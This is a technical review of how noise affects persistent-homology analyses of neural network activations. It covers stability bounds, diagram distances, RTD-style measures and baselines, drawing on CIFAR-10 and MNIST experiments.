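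Cohen-Steiner and colleagues argue that a feature's importance and its stability are nearly the same, since one can measure importance by how much change it takes to remove the feature. This argument is the formal basis for trusting long bars over short ones.

### From image noise to the diagram

For point clouds, Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, give a version of the theorem that compares distances between points. It applies directly to a probe set, because each clean activation xᵢ has a known noisy partner yᵢ. Let nᵢ be the noise in picture i. Let L be the layer's Lipschitz constant, the smallest number such that two pictures at distance r never give activations more than L × r apart. Then, with Euclidean distance,

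d_B ≤ max |d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)| ≤ 2 max ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖ ≤ 2L max ‖nᵢ‖.

The bottleneck distance is at most the largest change in any pairwise distance. That change is at most twice the largest displacement of an activation, which is at most L times the size of the image noise.

To see why the first inequality holds, suppose noise changes no pairwise distance by more than δ. Every edge in the clean complex at scale ε is then in the noisy complex by scale ε + δ, and so is every triangle, because a triangle is included once all its edges are. The same is true with the clean and noisy complexes swapped. A feature that appears at scale b and disappears at scale d in one filtration must therefore exist in the other at least from b + δ to d − δ, if that interval is not empty.

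The second inequality follows from the triangle inequality, because if two points each move by at most m, the distance between them changes by at most 2m. The third is the definition of L.

The general theorem does not need matched pictures or clouds of equal size. It uses the Gromov-Hausdorff distance, which is found by giving each point at least one partner in the other cloud, in the way that changes distances least, and halving that change. The bottleneck distance is at most twice the Gromov-Hausdorff distance. *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024) lists the same bound alongside one for the Čech complex, a relative of the Vietoris-Rips complex that includes a triangle when balls around its three corners share a point. For the Čech complex, the bound is the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of one cloud lies from the nearest point of the other. Both distances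 are zero in the example of the swapped cat and truck, so these bounds, like the diagram, do not depend on class labels.

Cosine distance, the default in HOLE, violates the triangle inequality, but Chazal and colleagues observe that the first step of the chain does not depend on that inequality. Turner (2016) notes in *Rips filtrations for quasi-metric spaces and asymmetric functions with stability results* that symmetry alone is enough.

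The second step also has a cosine version. For activations rescaled to length 1, the cosine distance between two of them changes by at most the sum of their displacements. Cosine distances never exceed 2, so matching every finite H0 bar to the diagonal shows that the bottleneck distance between two H0 diagrams is at most 1. A bound above 1 therefore adds no information about the H0 diagram.

The Euclidean bound can be exact. If noise moves the inner two of the earlier points 0, 1, 5 and 6 to 1.5 and 4.5, the largest displacement is 0.5, so the bound is 1. The merge distances change from 1, 1 and 4 to 1.5, 1.5 and 3. The largest difference in the best matching is 1, between 4 and 3, so the bottleneck distance equals the bound.

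### When a feature must survive

A point with persistence p lies p/2 from the diagonal. If p/2 is larger than the bottleneck distance, the best matching cannot pair the point with the diagonal, so it must pair it with a feature in the other diagram. This gives the survival rule that a feature must survive if its persistence exceeds twice the bottleneck distance.

In the example, the bottleneck distance is 1, so the bar of length 4 is guaranteed to survive. In general, a surviving feature can lose up to twice the bottleneck distance in persistence, because its birth and death can both move. H0 bars lose at most the bottleneck distance, since their births stay at zero. The bar of length 4 shrinks to 3. The two bars of length 1 are not guaranteed to survive, although both do and grow to 1.5. Every short bar can therefore disappear even when the bottleneck distance is small.

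Here, a feature survives if the noisy diagram contains a partner for it, even if different images form the cluster.

To guarantee that clusters still agree with classes, a theorem has to track individual points. Single linkage joins two pictures x and y at a scale u(x, y), which is the longest step in the chain between them that keeps its longest step as short as possible. If no pairwise distance changes by more than δ, the longest step of every chain changes by at most δ, and so does u(x, y). Suppose that on clean pictures every class is in one piece by scale a, and no two classes join before scale b. With noise, every class is in one piece by a + δ, and no two classes join before b − δ. If b − a is greater than 2δ, some scale still separates the classes perfectly. In the four-point example, a = 1, b = 4 and δ = 1, so any scale between 2 and 3 separates them.

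HOLE's vision transformer does not meet the starting condition of this guarantee, because no scale at layer 11 separated the ten classes perfectly. The best combined score for purity and homogeneity on clean images was about 0.93, and perfect separation would have scored 1. The argument could still apply to a subset of well-separated images, but not to the clustering as a whole.

### Why the bound is usually too loose

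A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5 before any clipping. The bound on the bottleneck distance is about 11L, and the survival rule guarantees only that features with persistence above about 22L survive.

Almost no cluster can meet this requirement. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two unrelated pictures are typically 0.25 × √2 × √3,072 ≈ 20 apart. By the definition of L, their activations are then at most about 20L apart. The bar between two clusters cannot be longer than the distance between their closest members, so it will normally be shorter than 20L, which is below the threshold of 22L. A larger L allows longer bars but raises the threshold in proportion.

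At σ = 0.04, the mildest level in CIFAR-10-C, the threshold falls to about 9L. A bar could exceed this only if the network stretched the gap between two groups at nearly half its maximum rate or more. Real networks probably stretch most gaps far less. Agerberg, Guidolin and colleagues note in *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) that the Lipschitz constant of a deep network is typically very large and can be hard to compute.

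The Lipschitz constant measures how much the network stretches differences in the direction it stretches most, whereas random noise spreads over all directions. Suppose a linear layer multiplies one direction of pixel space by 10 and all others by 0.1. Its Lipschitz constant is 10, so for noise of length 5.5, the bound on how far an activation moves is 10 × 5.5 = 55. But the noise is typically only 0.1 along the stretched direction, which the layer increases to 1, and the layer shrinks the rest from 5.5 to 0.55. The activation therefore moves by about 1.1, a fiftieth of the bound.

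The bound also doesn't depend on whether noise is fine or coarse. At the input size of HOLE's transformer, σ = 0.1 noise has a length of about 39 whether it is added after the image is enlarged (0.1 × √150,528) or before (5.5 × 7, if enlargement copies pixels). The chain gives the same bound for both, although the order may greatly affect accuracy.

Noise may move the diagram only slightly, but the bound is too weak to guarantee this. Anyone with access to the activations can compute the largest change in pairwise distance directly, without using L, or compute the bottleneck distance itself. The survival rule is then useful again, because it applies to measured distances as well as to bounds.

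### Outliers and the Wasserstein distance

Even with measured activations, the bound depends on the images in the probe set whose activations move the most. If 199 of 200 activations stay in place and one moves by 10, the bound is as weak as if all 200 had moved by 10.

Sometimes this pessimism is justified, because one misplaced point can bridge two groups. For example, take points at 0, 0.5, 1, 5 and 6. If noise moves the point at 0.5 to 3 and leaves the others in place, the longest bar shrinks from 4 to 2 and the bottleneck distance is 2. In other cases, such as when the displaced point lands inside the other cluster, the diagram hardly changes.

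The Wasserstein distance takes all the matched pairs into account. For a chosen p ≥ 1, it is calculated by raising the distance between the two points in each pair to the power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root. In the example where 0, 1, 5 and 6 become 0, 1.5, 4.5 and 6, the distances within the pairs are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The Wasserstein distance is 2 for p = 1 and 1.22 for p = 2, and it approaches the bottleneck distance of 1 as p grows. An upper bound on the Wasserstein distance for small p is therefore stronger than the same bound on the bottleneck distance.

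Skraba and Turner (2020), in *Wasserstein Stability for Persistence Diagrams*, proved stability theorems for the p-Wasserstein distance for every p. They describe bottleneck bounds as often very pessimistic when there are outliers. Their basic theorem bounds the Wasserstein distance by the p-norm of the changes in the filtration (the p-th root of the sum of their p-th powers), so one large change adds only one term to the sum instead of setting the whole bound.

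For point clouds, though, there are many changes to add up. A Vietoris-Rips filtration on 200 points has 19,900 edges and more than 1.3 million triangles, and moving one point can change the lengths of 199 edges. *Stability and Inference of the Euler Characteristic Transform* (2023) points out that, for a related topological summary, bounds derived from this theorem depend on the number of simplices and loosen as data points are added. The Wasserstein distance is a good way to measure typical change, but its theorem does not restore a useful guarantee for noisy images.

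### A test on handwritten digits

In *Noise robustness of persistent homology on greyscale images, across filtrations and signatures*, Turkeš, Nys and colleagues (2021) tested how stable persistent homology is in practice. They computed it on the pixels of 1,000 MNIST digits, not on a network's activations. Their results therefore show how robust the method is to noise in an image, but not whether a network's layers dampen or amplify that noise.

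Four of the six filtrations work on the pixel grid. The binary filtration uses only whether a pixel is dark, the greyscale filtration adds pixels from darkest to lightest, the density filtration counts the dark pixels near each pixel, and the radial filtration adds dark pixels by distance from a corner. The other two, the Rips filtration and a variant called distance-to-a-measure (DTM), treat the dark pixels as a point cloud. DTM averages over many near neighbours, so a lone pixel has little influence.

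The table gives the average 2-Wasserstein distance between the diagrams of a clean digit and its noisy version, at the stronger of two settings for each noise type. In each cell, the first number is for components (H0) and the second for loops (H1). The filtrations use different units, so numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Filtration | Gaussian, σ = 20 of 255 | Salt-and-pepper, 10% | Shot, factor 100 |
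|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.00 / 0.02 | 2.43 / 0.52 | 0.64 / 0.66 |
| Greyscale | 92.04 / 34.23 | 611.47 / 118.86 | 125.29 / 132.88 |
| Density | 0.41 / 0.17 | 2.35 / 1.21 | 2.10 / 1.06 |
| Radial | 0.29 / 0.35 | 46.66 / 8.83 | 12.07 / 11.37 |
| Rips | 0.63 / 0.34 | 8.48 / 1.80 | 3.29 / 1.56 |
| DTM | 1.05 / 0.41 | 5.88 / 1.16 | 3.30 / 1.08 |

Gaussian noise moved the diagrams least in every row, but it was also the weakest noise. The Euclidean distance between clean and noisy pixel values averaged 413 for Gaussian, 1,092 for shot and 1,561 for salt-and-pepper noise. Dividing the greyscale results by these distances gives a fairer comparison. Per unit of pixel change, salt-and-pepper noise still moved the components most (0.39, against 0.22 for Gaussian and 0.11 for shot noise), while shot noise moved the loops most (0.12, against 0.08 for the other two).

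The geometry of the digits explains this pattern. Salt-and-pepper noise scatters black dots over the white background, and each dot is a new component. Shot noise does not change white pixels, but it damages the strokes and can break a loop or open a one-pixel hole.

Changing a single pixel can affect the filtrations very differently. When Turkeš and colleagues added a black pixel inside the hole of a digit 0, the loop's death fell from 8.94 to 6.40 in the Rips filtration, but only from 12.81 to 12.32 with DTM. In a digit 6, turning one black pixel of the ring white removed the hole from the greyscale diagram, but the Rips filtration bridged the gap and kept the loop. DTM's advantage under salt-and-pepper noise looks smaller in the averages over all 1,000 digits than in the digit 0 example.

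The experiment also shows that the size of the theoretical bound is a poor guide to how far the diagrams move. Rotating the digits by 90 degrees changed the greyscale filtration values by 2,708 on average but moved the H0 diagrams by only 0.04. Gaussian noise changed the filtration values by only 413 but moved the diagrams by 92.

Many machine-learning methods need vectors, so researchers often convert diagrams into vectors. Turkeš and colleagues tried two conversions, persistence landscapes and persistence images, which give more weight to long-lived features than the diagram distance does. In the Rips filtration, salt-and-pepper noise moved the H0 diagrams 2.6 times as far as shot noise did. The ratio was 6.4 for landscapes and 7.2 for persistence images. Neither conversion has a stability theorem for the ordinary Euclidean distance between vectors, although most applications use that distance.

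### Stable features, unstable classification

Turkeš and colleagues then trained a support vector machine classifier on the topological summaries of clean digits and tested it on noisy ones. Under both salt-and-pepper and shot noise, every filtration had at least one combination of dimension and summary for which accuracy fell by at least 35% relative to clean digits. Gaussian noise caused such a loss only for the greyscale filtration. A classifier trained on the raw pixels lost no accuracy under any of the three kinds of noise. It did much worse when the digits were rotated or shifted, which many of the topological summaries tolerated.

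The stability theorem does give a guarantee for greyscale images under Gaussian noise. With σ = 20, the largest change among a digit's 784 pixels is usually between 60 and 80, so the survival rule guarantees every loop with persistence above about 160. The hole in the digit 0 mentioned above runs from 17 to 255, a persistence of 238, so it must survive. Classification still suffered, probably because noise adds many short-lived features. Each lies close to the diagonal and hardly affects the bottleneck distance, but together they change the classifier's input.

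MNIST is a hard test for topology. Nearly every digit has one component and at most two holes, so one spurious hole can make a digit look like another. Turkeš and colleagues expect better results on data whose classes differ more in their number of holes. Some summaries were also so inaccurate on clean digits that noise could hardly make them worse. For example, the binary H0 summary gave the right answer for only 10% of clean digits, no better than guessing.

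An image can still contain information about shape when its persistence diagram is damaged. Peek, Skerritt and Chalup (2025), in *Noise-Robust Topology Estimation of 2D Image Data via Neural Networks*, trained a convolutional network to estimate from a corrupted black-and-white image how many components and holes it had before the corruption. They compared the network with a persistent-homology pipeline whose thresholds they tuned separately for each dataset, noise level and dimension, trying 15,625 combinations each time. The corruption mixed Gaussian noise with smoother random patterns and, on two of the three datasets, erosion of the edges.

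On synthetic images with up to 50 holes, the pipeline counted the holes in clean images perfectly, while the network was off by 0.10 on average. At the highest noise level, the pipeline's average error was 11.9 holes and the network's was 0.90. Peek and colleagues conclude that their networks consistently did better, but on images of porous materials, the pipeline counted components more accurately at the two middle noise levels, with errors of 1.6 and 2.4 against 2.5 and 3.9 for the network trained on those images last.

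The network's advantage depended on being trained on the same kinds of images and noise it was tested on, so it could learn what a typical hole looks like. The version trained only on synthetic images was off by 27 components on clean images of porous materials, while the pipeline was off by 1.4. The experiment still shows that a noisy image can contain information about the original shape that persistent homology no longer recovers. The same could be true of noisy activations.

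### Certificates from stable summaries

Stability theorems are more useful when every later step of a method also has a known, small Lipschitz constant. Agerberg and colleagues built a classifier for persistence diagrams that meets this condition. It can certify a prediction by proving that no change to the diagram below a certain size would alter the label.

The classifier first converts the diagram into a stable rank. For each t, this is the smallest number of points in any diagram within distance t of the original. Under the bottleneck distance, removing a feature changes the diagram by half that feature's persistence, so the stable rank at t counts the features with persistence above 2t. By the survival rule, these are exactly the features guaranteed to survive a change of size t. The vector that represents the stable rank as a function of t changes by no more than the diagram does.

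The vector then passes through a network whose neurons compute ‖x − w‖∞ + b, the largest coordinate difference between the input x and a learned vector w, plus a learned offset b. Each neuron's output never changes by more than its input does. The system's class scores therefore change by at most K times the bottleneck distance, where K is a known constant, equal to 1 in the reported experiments.

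Let M be the margin, the correct class's score minus the next-highest score. A change of size ε in the diagram can lower the correct class's score by at most Kε and raise the runner-up's by at most Kε, so the prediction cannot change as long as ε is less than M/(2K). With K = 1 and a margin of 3, every diagram less than 1.5 from the original gets the same label.

Agerberg and colleagues tested the method on ORBIT5K, which contains 5,000 simulated point clouds of 1,000 points each. The task is to identify which of five parameter values generated a cloud, using only the diagram of its loops. They compared it with PersLay, a network for persistence diagrams that has no such guarantee, by searching for small changes to the diagrams that would fool it.

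| Size of change ε | Certified classifier | PersLay under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.6% | 84.4% |
| 0.00001 | 79.6% | 27.4% |
| 0.01 | 78.8% | 27.4% |
| 0.1 | 74.6% | 24.8% |
| 1 | 51.3% | 24.8% |

The comparison is biased in PersLay's favour, because a stronger attack could only lower its figures, whereas the certified figures are guaranteed minimums. A change of size 1 is also substantial, because diagrams from the same class are on average between 0.9 and 5.0 apart, depending on the class. PersLay's collapse at a tiny ε is consistent with the problem with the greyscale digits. Agerberg and colleagues suggest that it may come from extra points near the diagonal, which an attacker can add while barely changing the diagram in bottleneck distance. The guarantee lowers accuracy on unaltered diagrams by about five percentage points.

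Extending such a certificate to noisy images would require the Lipschitz chain again. A diagram computed from a layer's activations moves by at most 2L times the length of the image noise, so the certificate would hold only for noise shorter than M/(4KL). For noise with σ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the margin M would have to exceed 22KL. The certificate would also guarantee only the label of the whole cloud of activations, such as which network produced it, not the predicted class of any single image.

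## Comparing clean and corrupted inputs inside a network

Researchers have to measure how far noise moves the activations of a real network, because the stability theorems do not give this distance. The measurement involves a series of choices, some of which can determine whether the clusters appear to survive. HOLE is a good example because each of its steps is simple.

### The procedure

1. Fix a balanced probe set, such as HOLE's 200 CIFAR-10 images, and select it with a fixed random seed.
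2. Corrupt the same 200 images with a fully specified noise model, so that every clean image has a noisy partner.
3. Run both sets through the trained network and record the activations of one layer with forward hooks.
4. Flatten each image's activations into a single vector.
5. Compute the distance between every two vectors in the clean set and, separately, in the noisy set. This gives two tables of 200 by 200 distances.
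6. Build a filtration from each table. To follow clusters, it is enough to sort the 19,900 distances and join points in that order.
7. Summarise each filtration, for example by its persistence diagram or by its clusters at a chosen scale.
8. Compare the two summaries, and check whether they differ by more than two clean summaries would.

Athreya and Rosen compared clean and corrupted inputs by eye for the noise they added themselves, mostly using flow diagrams in which coloured bands show the images of each class merging as ε grows. They give numerical cluster measures only for CIFAR-10-C.

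The probe set should be balanced because small classes look less coherent than large ones. Athreya and Rosen drew uneven probe sets from clean images and measured the share of each class that fell in its largest cluster. This share was 91% to 93% for classes with at least 15 images, depending on how uneven the set was, but only 77% to 82% for classes with at most five. The network's accuracy stayed near 96% throughout, so the difference came from the sampling. In an uneven probe set, a class could look fragile under noise just because it has few images.

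### Layer, vector and distance

A layer can appear stable under noise because it had few clusters to begin with. In layers 0 to 6 of HOLE's vision transformer, nearly every clean image is a cluster of its own. Noise has almost nothing to break up there, so homogeneity would stay near its minimum of 0.05 at any noise level. Athreya and Rosen study noise at layer 11, the last encoder layer, and at the last convolutional stage of their ResNet-50.

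For each image, a layer of the ViT-B/16 outputs 197 vectors of 768 numbers, one for each of 196 image patches and one for an extra token that collects information about the whole image. Flattening them all into a single vector would give 151,296 numbers. Athreya and Rosen describe their point clouds as 768-dimensional, so they must have selected one token or averaged several, but they do not specify which. If noise disturbed the 196 patch vectors independently, averaging them would shrink the disturbance by a factor of 14, while selecting a single token would not reduce it at this step.

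Convolutional layers raise a similar question, because they produce a column of activations at every position in the image. In *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, Purvine and colleagues try several ways of choosing positions:

- one random position per image
- every position
- the position with the longest activation vector
- the one or five positions that respond most to the foreground, or to the background

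These rules give clouds that differ in size and in what they describe. Taking every position, for instance, makes the cloud describe parts of objects more than whole images. Under some rules, noise can also change which position is chosen. If the longest vector in a clean picture of a dog lies over its head, but noise produces a longer one in a corner, the comparison is between the head and a patch of background. Choosing the positions on the clean images and reusing them for the noisy ones avoids this.

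The choice of distance determines which changes are detectable. If noise halved the length of every activation vector without changing its direction, every Euclidean bar would shrink by half, but the cosine distances would stay the same. HOLE also offers other distances, including Mahalanobis distance, which rescales the space according to how the activations vary and correlate. With 200 points in 768 dimensions, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so this distance needs a correction. The clean and noisy clouds should also share one covariance estimate, because estimating it separately for each would remove part of the effect of the noise.

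### Distances between diagrams

The bottleneck and Wasserstein distances compare the clean and noisy persistence diagrams by finding a best matching between their points. The sliced Wasserstein distance takes less computation. It projects the points of both diagrams onto a line through the origin, computes the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of projected values, and combines the results over lines at all angles. On each line, the best matching pairs the values in sorted order, so no search is needed.

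None of these distances uses the pairing of clean and noisy images, so all three are zero in the earlier example of the swapped cat and truck.

Purvine and colleagues tested sliced Wasserstein distance for comparing layers. They trained 100 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and built a point cloud for every convolutional layer from 1,000 test images, representing each image by its longest activation vector. They measured the distance from each layer of one network to every layer of the same network and to every layer of the other 99. The two patterns of distances were nearly the same, with an average correlation of about 0.91. The measure therefore depends on a layer's position in the network and hardly at all on random variation in training.

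The measure did worse on a test of sensitivity. Purvine and colleagues removed principal components, the main directions along which a cloud varies, and measured the distance between the reduced cloud and the original. They counted a removal as detectable if this distance exceeded the average distance to the same layer in the other 99 networks. The result depended heavily on the layer's depth, and they conclude that the measure fails the test. They suspect that it fails partly because each image is represented by one position.

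A small sliced Wasserstein distance between clean and noisy point clouds is weak evidence of stability, because a layer can lose much of its variation while the distance stays small. A distance larger than the one between separately trained networks would be much better evidence of change.

### Measures that use the pairing

Representation Topology Divergence (RTD) compares two point clouds whose points correspond one to one, such as a network's representations of clean and noisy versions of the same images. It computes the pairwise distances within each cloud and, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes, divides them by their 90th percentile to put the two clouds on a similar scale. For every pair of images, it then takes the smaller of the clean and noisy distances. At any distance threshold, the graph built from these smaller distances contains all the edges of both the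 clean and noisy graphs.

If noise leaves all distances unchanged, this combined graph equals the clean graph. Otherwise, some groups of images may join later in the clean graph than in the combined one. RTD records each such delay as an interval, along with similar intervals for loops, and adds up their lengths. Swapping the roles of the two clouds can give a different total, so the usual score is the average of the two totals. The suggested default also averages over ten random subsets of 500 images, each larger than HOLE's whole probe set.

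Ballester and colleagues describe an experiment in which RTD could detect images from a shifted distribution by comparing their representations with those of the original images. This resembles comparing clean and noisy images, although a distribution shift can involve much more than pixel noise.

Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025), in *RTD-Lite*, keep only the part about clusters, which makes the calculation short:

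RTD-lite(clean, noisy) = MST(clean) − MST(smaller distances),

where MST is the total edge length of a minimum spanning tree. Take the earlier example of cats at 0 and 1 and trucks at 5 and 6, in which noise swaps the second cat and the first truck. The clean tree has edges of length 1, 1 and 4, a total of 6. In the table of smaller distances, each cat is at distance 1 from the other cat and from one truck, and the trucks are at distance 1 from each other. Three edges of length 1 therefore connect all four images. RTD-lite is 6 − 3 = 3 before any rescaling.

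The simplification made little difference in one practical test. Tulchinskii and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from ten random seeds and used each measure to find the matching layer in another network. RTD and RTD-lite both succeeded in 98% of cases, compared with 96% for centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular similarity measure that doesn't use topology.

But RTD-lite can change in the wrong direction. Tulchinskii and colleagues split a single cluster of 300 points into between two and twelve clusters arranged on a circle. When they compared each version with the original, RTD-lite fell steadily as the number of clusters rose. They explain that many clusters on a circle start to resemble a single cluster again. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (Wang and Hu, 2026) repeats the experiment and treats the same trend as a fault. Both interpretations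 are defensible for points on a circle, but when noise breaks clusters into fragments, a score that falls as the fragments multiply would be misleading.

Wang and Hu propose a symmetric version, SRTD, which also uses the table of larger distances. Its light form is

SRTD-lite = MST(larger distances) − MST(smaller distances).

SRTD-lite gives one score without requiring a choice of direction, and that score rose with the number of clusters in the experiment. For the swapped cat and truck, the tree of larger distances has edges of 4, 5 and 5, which total 14, so SRTD-lite is 14 − 3 = 11.

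Neither score has an upper limit, and both depend on the number of images and the scale of the distances. Wang and Hu also found that a few pairs of images can contribute much of the total. In an eight-layer convolutional network, SRTD-lite sometimes rated the final layer as closer to an early layer than to a middle one. These problems are milder when researchers compare noise levels at one layer using one probe set, because the sample size is constant. They are serious when researchers want to know which layer or network noise affects most.

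Wang and Hu offer Normalized Topological Similarity (NTS) for such comparisons. It is the rank correlation between clean and noisy values over all pairs of images that form an edge in either the clean or the noisy minimum spanning tree. The values are the distances between the images in one variant, NTS-E, and the scales at which their clusters merge in the other, NTS-M. Scores run from −1 to 1. Because NTS uses only ranks, it needs no rescaling, but it ignores how large the gaps between values are.

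### Mixup barcodes

In *Mixup Barcodes*, Wagner, Arustamyan and colleagues measure how two point clouds interleave. They compute the barcode of cloud A alone, then add the points of cloud B and record how much sooner each feature of A dies. If a bar runs from b to d, and the added points make it end at d′ instead, its mixup percentage is (d − d′)/(d − b). For clusters, a high percentage means that points of B bridge the gaps between points of A, and for loops, that they help fill the hole.

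With the cats as cloud A and the trucks as cloud B, the clean example has no mixup, because the two cats join at scale 1 with or without the trucks. After the swap, the cats are at 0 and 5. They join at scale 5 on their own but at scale 4 with the trucks present, which gives a mixup of 20%.

Wagner and colleagues compared mixup between classes in two datasets but did not study noise. On raw pixels, mixup was much higher for CIFAR-10 than for handwritten digits, often by a factor of about ten, though the highest average for any pair of CIFAR-10 classes was only 9%, between cars and deer. They also followed small networks through training on three classes from each dataset. In the last layer, mixup between clusters fell quickly for the digits, where accuracy reached 99%, but levelled off at a higher value for CIFAR-10, where accuracy reached 76%. This suggests that mixup increases as classes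 become harder to separate, but two datasets are too few to establish it.

The method needs both point clouds to lie in the same space. It can therefore compare two classes, or clean and noisy activations, at one layer, but not activations from layers of different widths. It does not use the pairing between clean and noisy images. The result depends on the order in which edges and triangles enter the filtration, so tied distances can affect it.

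### Purity, homogeneity and Q

Purity and homogeneity compare clusters with class labels instead of with another cloud. Purity falls when a cluster mixes classes, and homogeneity falls when a class splits across clusters. Much of the clustering literature uses "homogeneous" differently, to describe a cluster with a single class, which is closer to HOLE's purity.

As ε grows, clusters can only merge. A merged cluster's majority class has at most as many images as the majority classes of the two original clusters combined, so purity never rises. The largest cluster of a class can only gain members of that class, so homogeneity never falls. HOLE chooses the scale that maximises Q, a score that weights purity at 0.7 and homogeneity at 0.3. Athreya and Rosen chose these weights because they gave the best balance across their experiments, not on theoretical grounds, and the weights affect how damage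 from noise appears.

HOLE's rule selects a scale ε separately for each point cloud, so the clean and noisy clusters may come from different scales. One could instead use the clean scale for both. If noise increased all distances by half, the clusters would break apart at the clean scale but remain unchanged at a newly selected one. Using the clean scale tests whether clusters keep their size and spacing, while selecting a new one tests whether any scale still separates the classes, so a study should report both results.

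Homogeneity also does not measure how the images outside a class's largest cluster are grouped. A class of 20 images scores 0.5 whether it splits into two groups of ten or ten images stay together and the other ten each end up alone.

Two disturbances of the four-point example show how the measures differ. The first is the swap. The second is a squeeze, which keeps the cats at 0 and 1 and moves the trucks from 5 and 6 to 2.1 and 3.1. This shrinks the gap between the classes from 4 to 1.1, but each class still forms a single cluster.

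| Measure | No change | Swap | Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck distance | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wasserstein distance, p = 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.55 |
| RTD-lite, mean of both directions, not rescaled | 0 | 3 | 1.45 |
| SRTD-lite, not rescaled | 0 | 11 | 2.9 |
| NTS-E | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Mixup of the cats by the trucks | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Best Q | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |

The diagram distances do not detect the swap, even though it mixes up the classes completely. NTS-E, mixup and Q do not detect the squeeze, which removes nearly three quarters of the gap. Only the two RTD scores detect both, but they use no class labels and cannot show which disturbance hurts classification. A study of noise therefore needs at least two measures, one that uses labels and one that is sensitive to the size of the gaps.

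### How much change is more than chance

The baseline for any claim of change is the spread between clean probe sets. In the ten clean sets that Athreya and Rosen analysed, the number of components at layer 11 ranged from 18 to 52, with a mean of 34 and a standard deviation of 9. At layer 9 it ranged from 105 to 182. Two independent clean sets will therefore typically differ by about 13 components at layer 11, and a difference of 25 would not be remarkable.

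Using the same images for the clean and noisy clouds should reduce this variation, because an unusual image is probably unusual in both. Studies should then report the change within each probe set and how much it varies across several sets and several draws of the noise. Athreya and Rosen average their CIFAR-10-C results over three probe sets but do not give the changes within each set. For an average of three independent sets, the standard error from sampling alone is about 9/√3 ≈ 5 components.

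Clean probe sets with more components tended to have slightly higher accuracy, so a high count is not necessarily a bad sign. The correlation was 0.46, which is not statistically significant with ten sets. The set with 52 components had an accuracy of 97.5%, compared with 96.0% for the set with 18.

The filtered count, which leaves out small clusters, is much steadier and was always 9 or 10. But it measures damage from noise poorly, because the filter removes the small fragments that noise may create. The count could stay at 10 even if half of the images drifted away from the large clusters.

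The number of images matters as well:

| Images | Accuracy | Components at layer 11 | Components per image | Time for all 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90.0% | 13 | 0.26 | 0.5 seconds |
| 100 | 94.0% | 23 | 0.23 | 1 second |
| 250 | 95.6% | 23 | 0.09 | 12 seconds |
| 500 | 95.6% | 138 | 0.28 | 65 seconds |
| 1,000 | 95.4% | 260 | 0.26 | 6 minutes |
| 2,000 | 96.3% | 464 | 0.23 | 39 minutes |

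Athreya and Rosen argue that 200 images are enough because the topological signal has settled by that size. The raw number of components, however, keeps growing roughly in proportion to the number of images, at about one component for every four images, except at 250 images. That exception may come from the particular images or from the scale at which the components were counted. The ten probe sets of 200 images ranged from 0.09 to 0.26 components per image, so a value as low as 0.09 does occur by chance. Counts from probe sets of different sizes are not comparable, and dividing by the number of images only partly corrects this.

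Training can make an even larger difference. In another experiment with 1,000 images, Athreya and Rosen fine-tuned a ViT-Base differently and found only 37 components, compared with 260 for the ViT-Base in the table. Its accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 95.4%. Because the count differed sevenfold between two clean runs of the same architecture, it can be interpreted only relative to the network that produced it.

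Changes in accuracy also need a baseline. When accuracy is near 96%, its standard error on 200 images is √(0.96 × 0.04/200), or about 1.4 percentage points. Under speckle noise, the accuracy of HOLE's transformer fell from 96.0% to 94.5%, a net loss of three images. Suppose the noise turned three correct answers into wrong ones and corrected none. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, so this drop doesn't show that speckle noise harms the network.

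Paired measures such as RTD give exactly zero when a clean point cloud is compared with itself, so almost any noise, however faint, produces a positive score. Judging whether a score is large therefore requires a separate baseline. One option is the distance between separately trained networks, which Purvine and colleagues used. Another is the score for noise too faint to change any of the network's predictions.

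### Running costs

HOLE's running time limits the size of its probe sets. Doubling the number of images from 1,000 to 2,000 made the analysis take more than six times as long. The analysis of 2,000 images took 39 minutes. Computing the distances took 28 seconds of that, and tracking the clusters through the filtration took nearly all the rest. The width of the network matters much less. A network with more than a billion parameters and 1,408-dimensional activations took about 20 minutes for 1,000 images.

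Comparing clusters need not take this long. A minimum spanning tree gives every scale at which clusters merge, and computing one from a distance table takes time that grows only with the square of the number of images. Tulchinskii and colleagues used RTD-lite to compare two representations of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in 3.75 minutes. CKA took 36 minutes, and full RTD ran out of graphics memory. Wang and Hu found that NTS-E was faster than RTD-lite on samples of 5,000 to 30,000 images because it needs two spanning trees instead of three. Loops take far more computation because they require triangles, whose number grows with the cube of the number of images. Mixup barcodes are also still limited to small samples.

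A study of how noise affects clusters could therefore use all 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10-C instead of 200. One distance table would take about 0.4 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and the standard error of an accuracy near 96% would fall from 1.4 percentage points to 0.2.

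## How noise changes the clusters that classes form

Athreya and Rosen tested how noise affects class clusters in two experiments, and their descriptions of the damage seem to conflict. In the first experiment the classes merge, while in the second each class breaks apart but hardly mixes with the others. Both experiments use a ViT-B/16 at layer 11, where the classes form the clearest clusters when the images are clean.

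### Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise

In the first experiment, Athreya and Rosen added noise to the 200 pictures in their probe set and inspected cluster flow diagrams. Each diagram has five columns. The first groups the pictures by true class, and the last puts them all in one cluster. The middle three show the clusters at different values of ε. The software selects two of these values because their clusters match the classes best. Bands between the columns show how many pictures pass from one cluster to the next.

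Under Gaussian noise, the transformer's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 91.5%. The class bands remained coherent, but different classes merged somewhat earlier in the filtration than on clean images. Under salt-and-pepper noise, accuracy fell to 62.0% and the bands collapsed quickly, with most classes in a single component by the second filtration stage.

| Pictures | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
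|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.0% | 89.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 91.5% | 63.0% |
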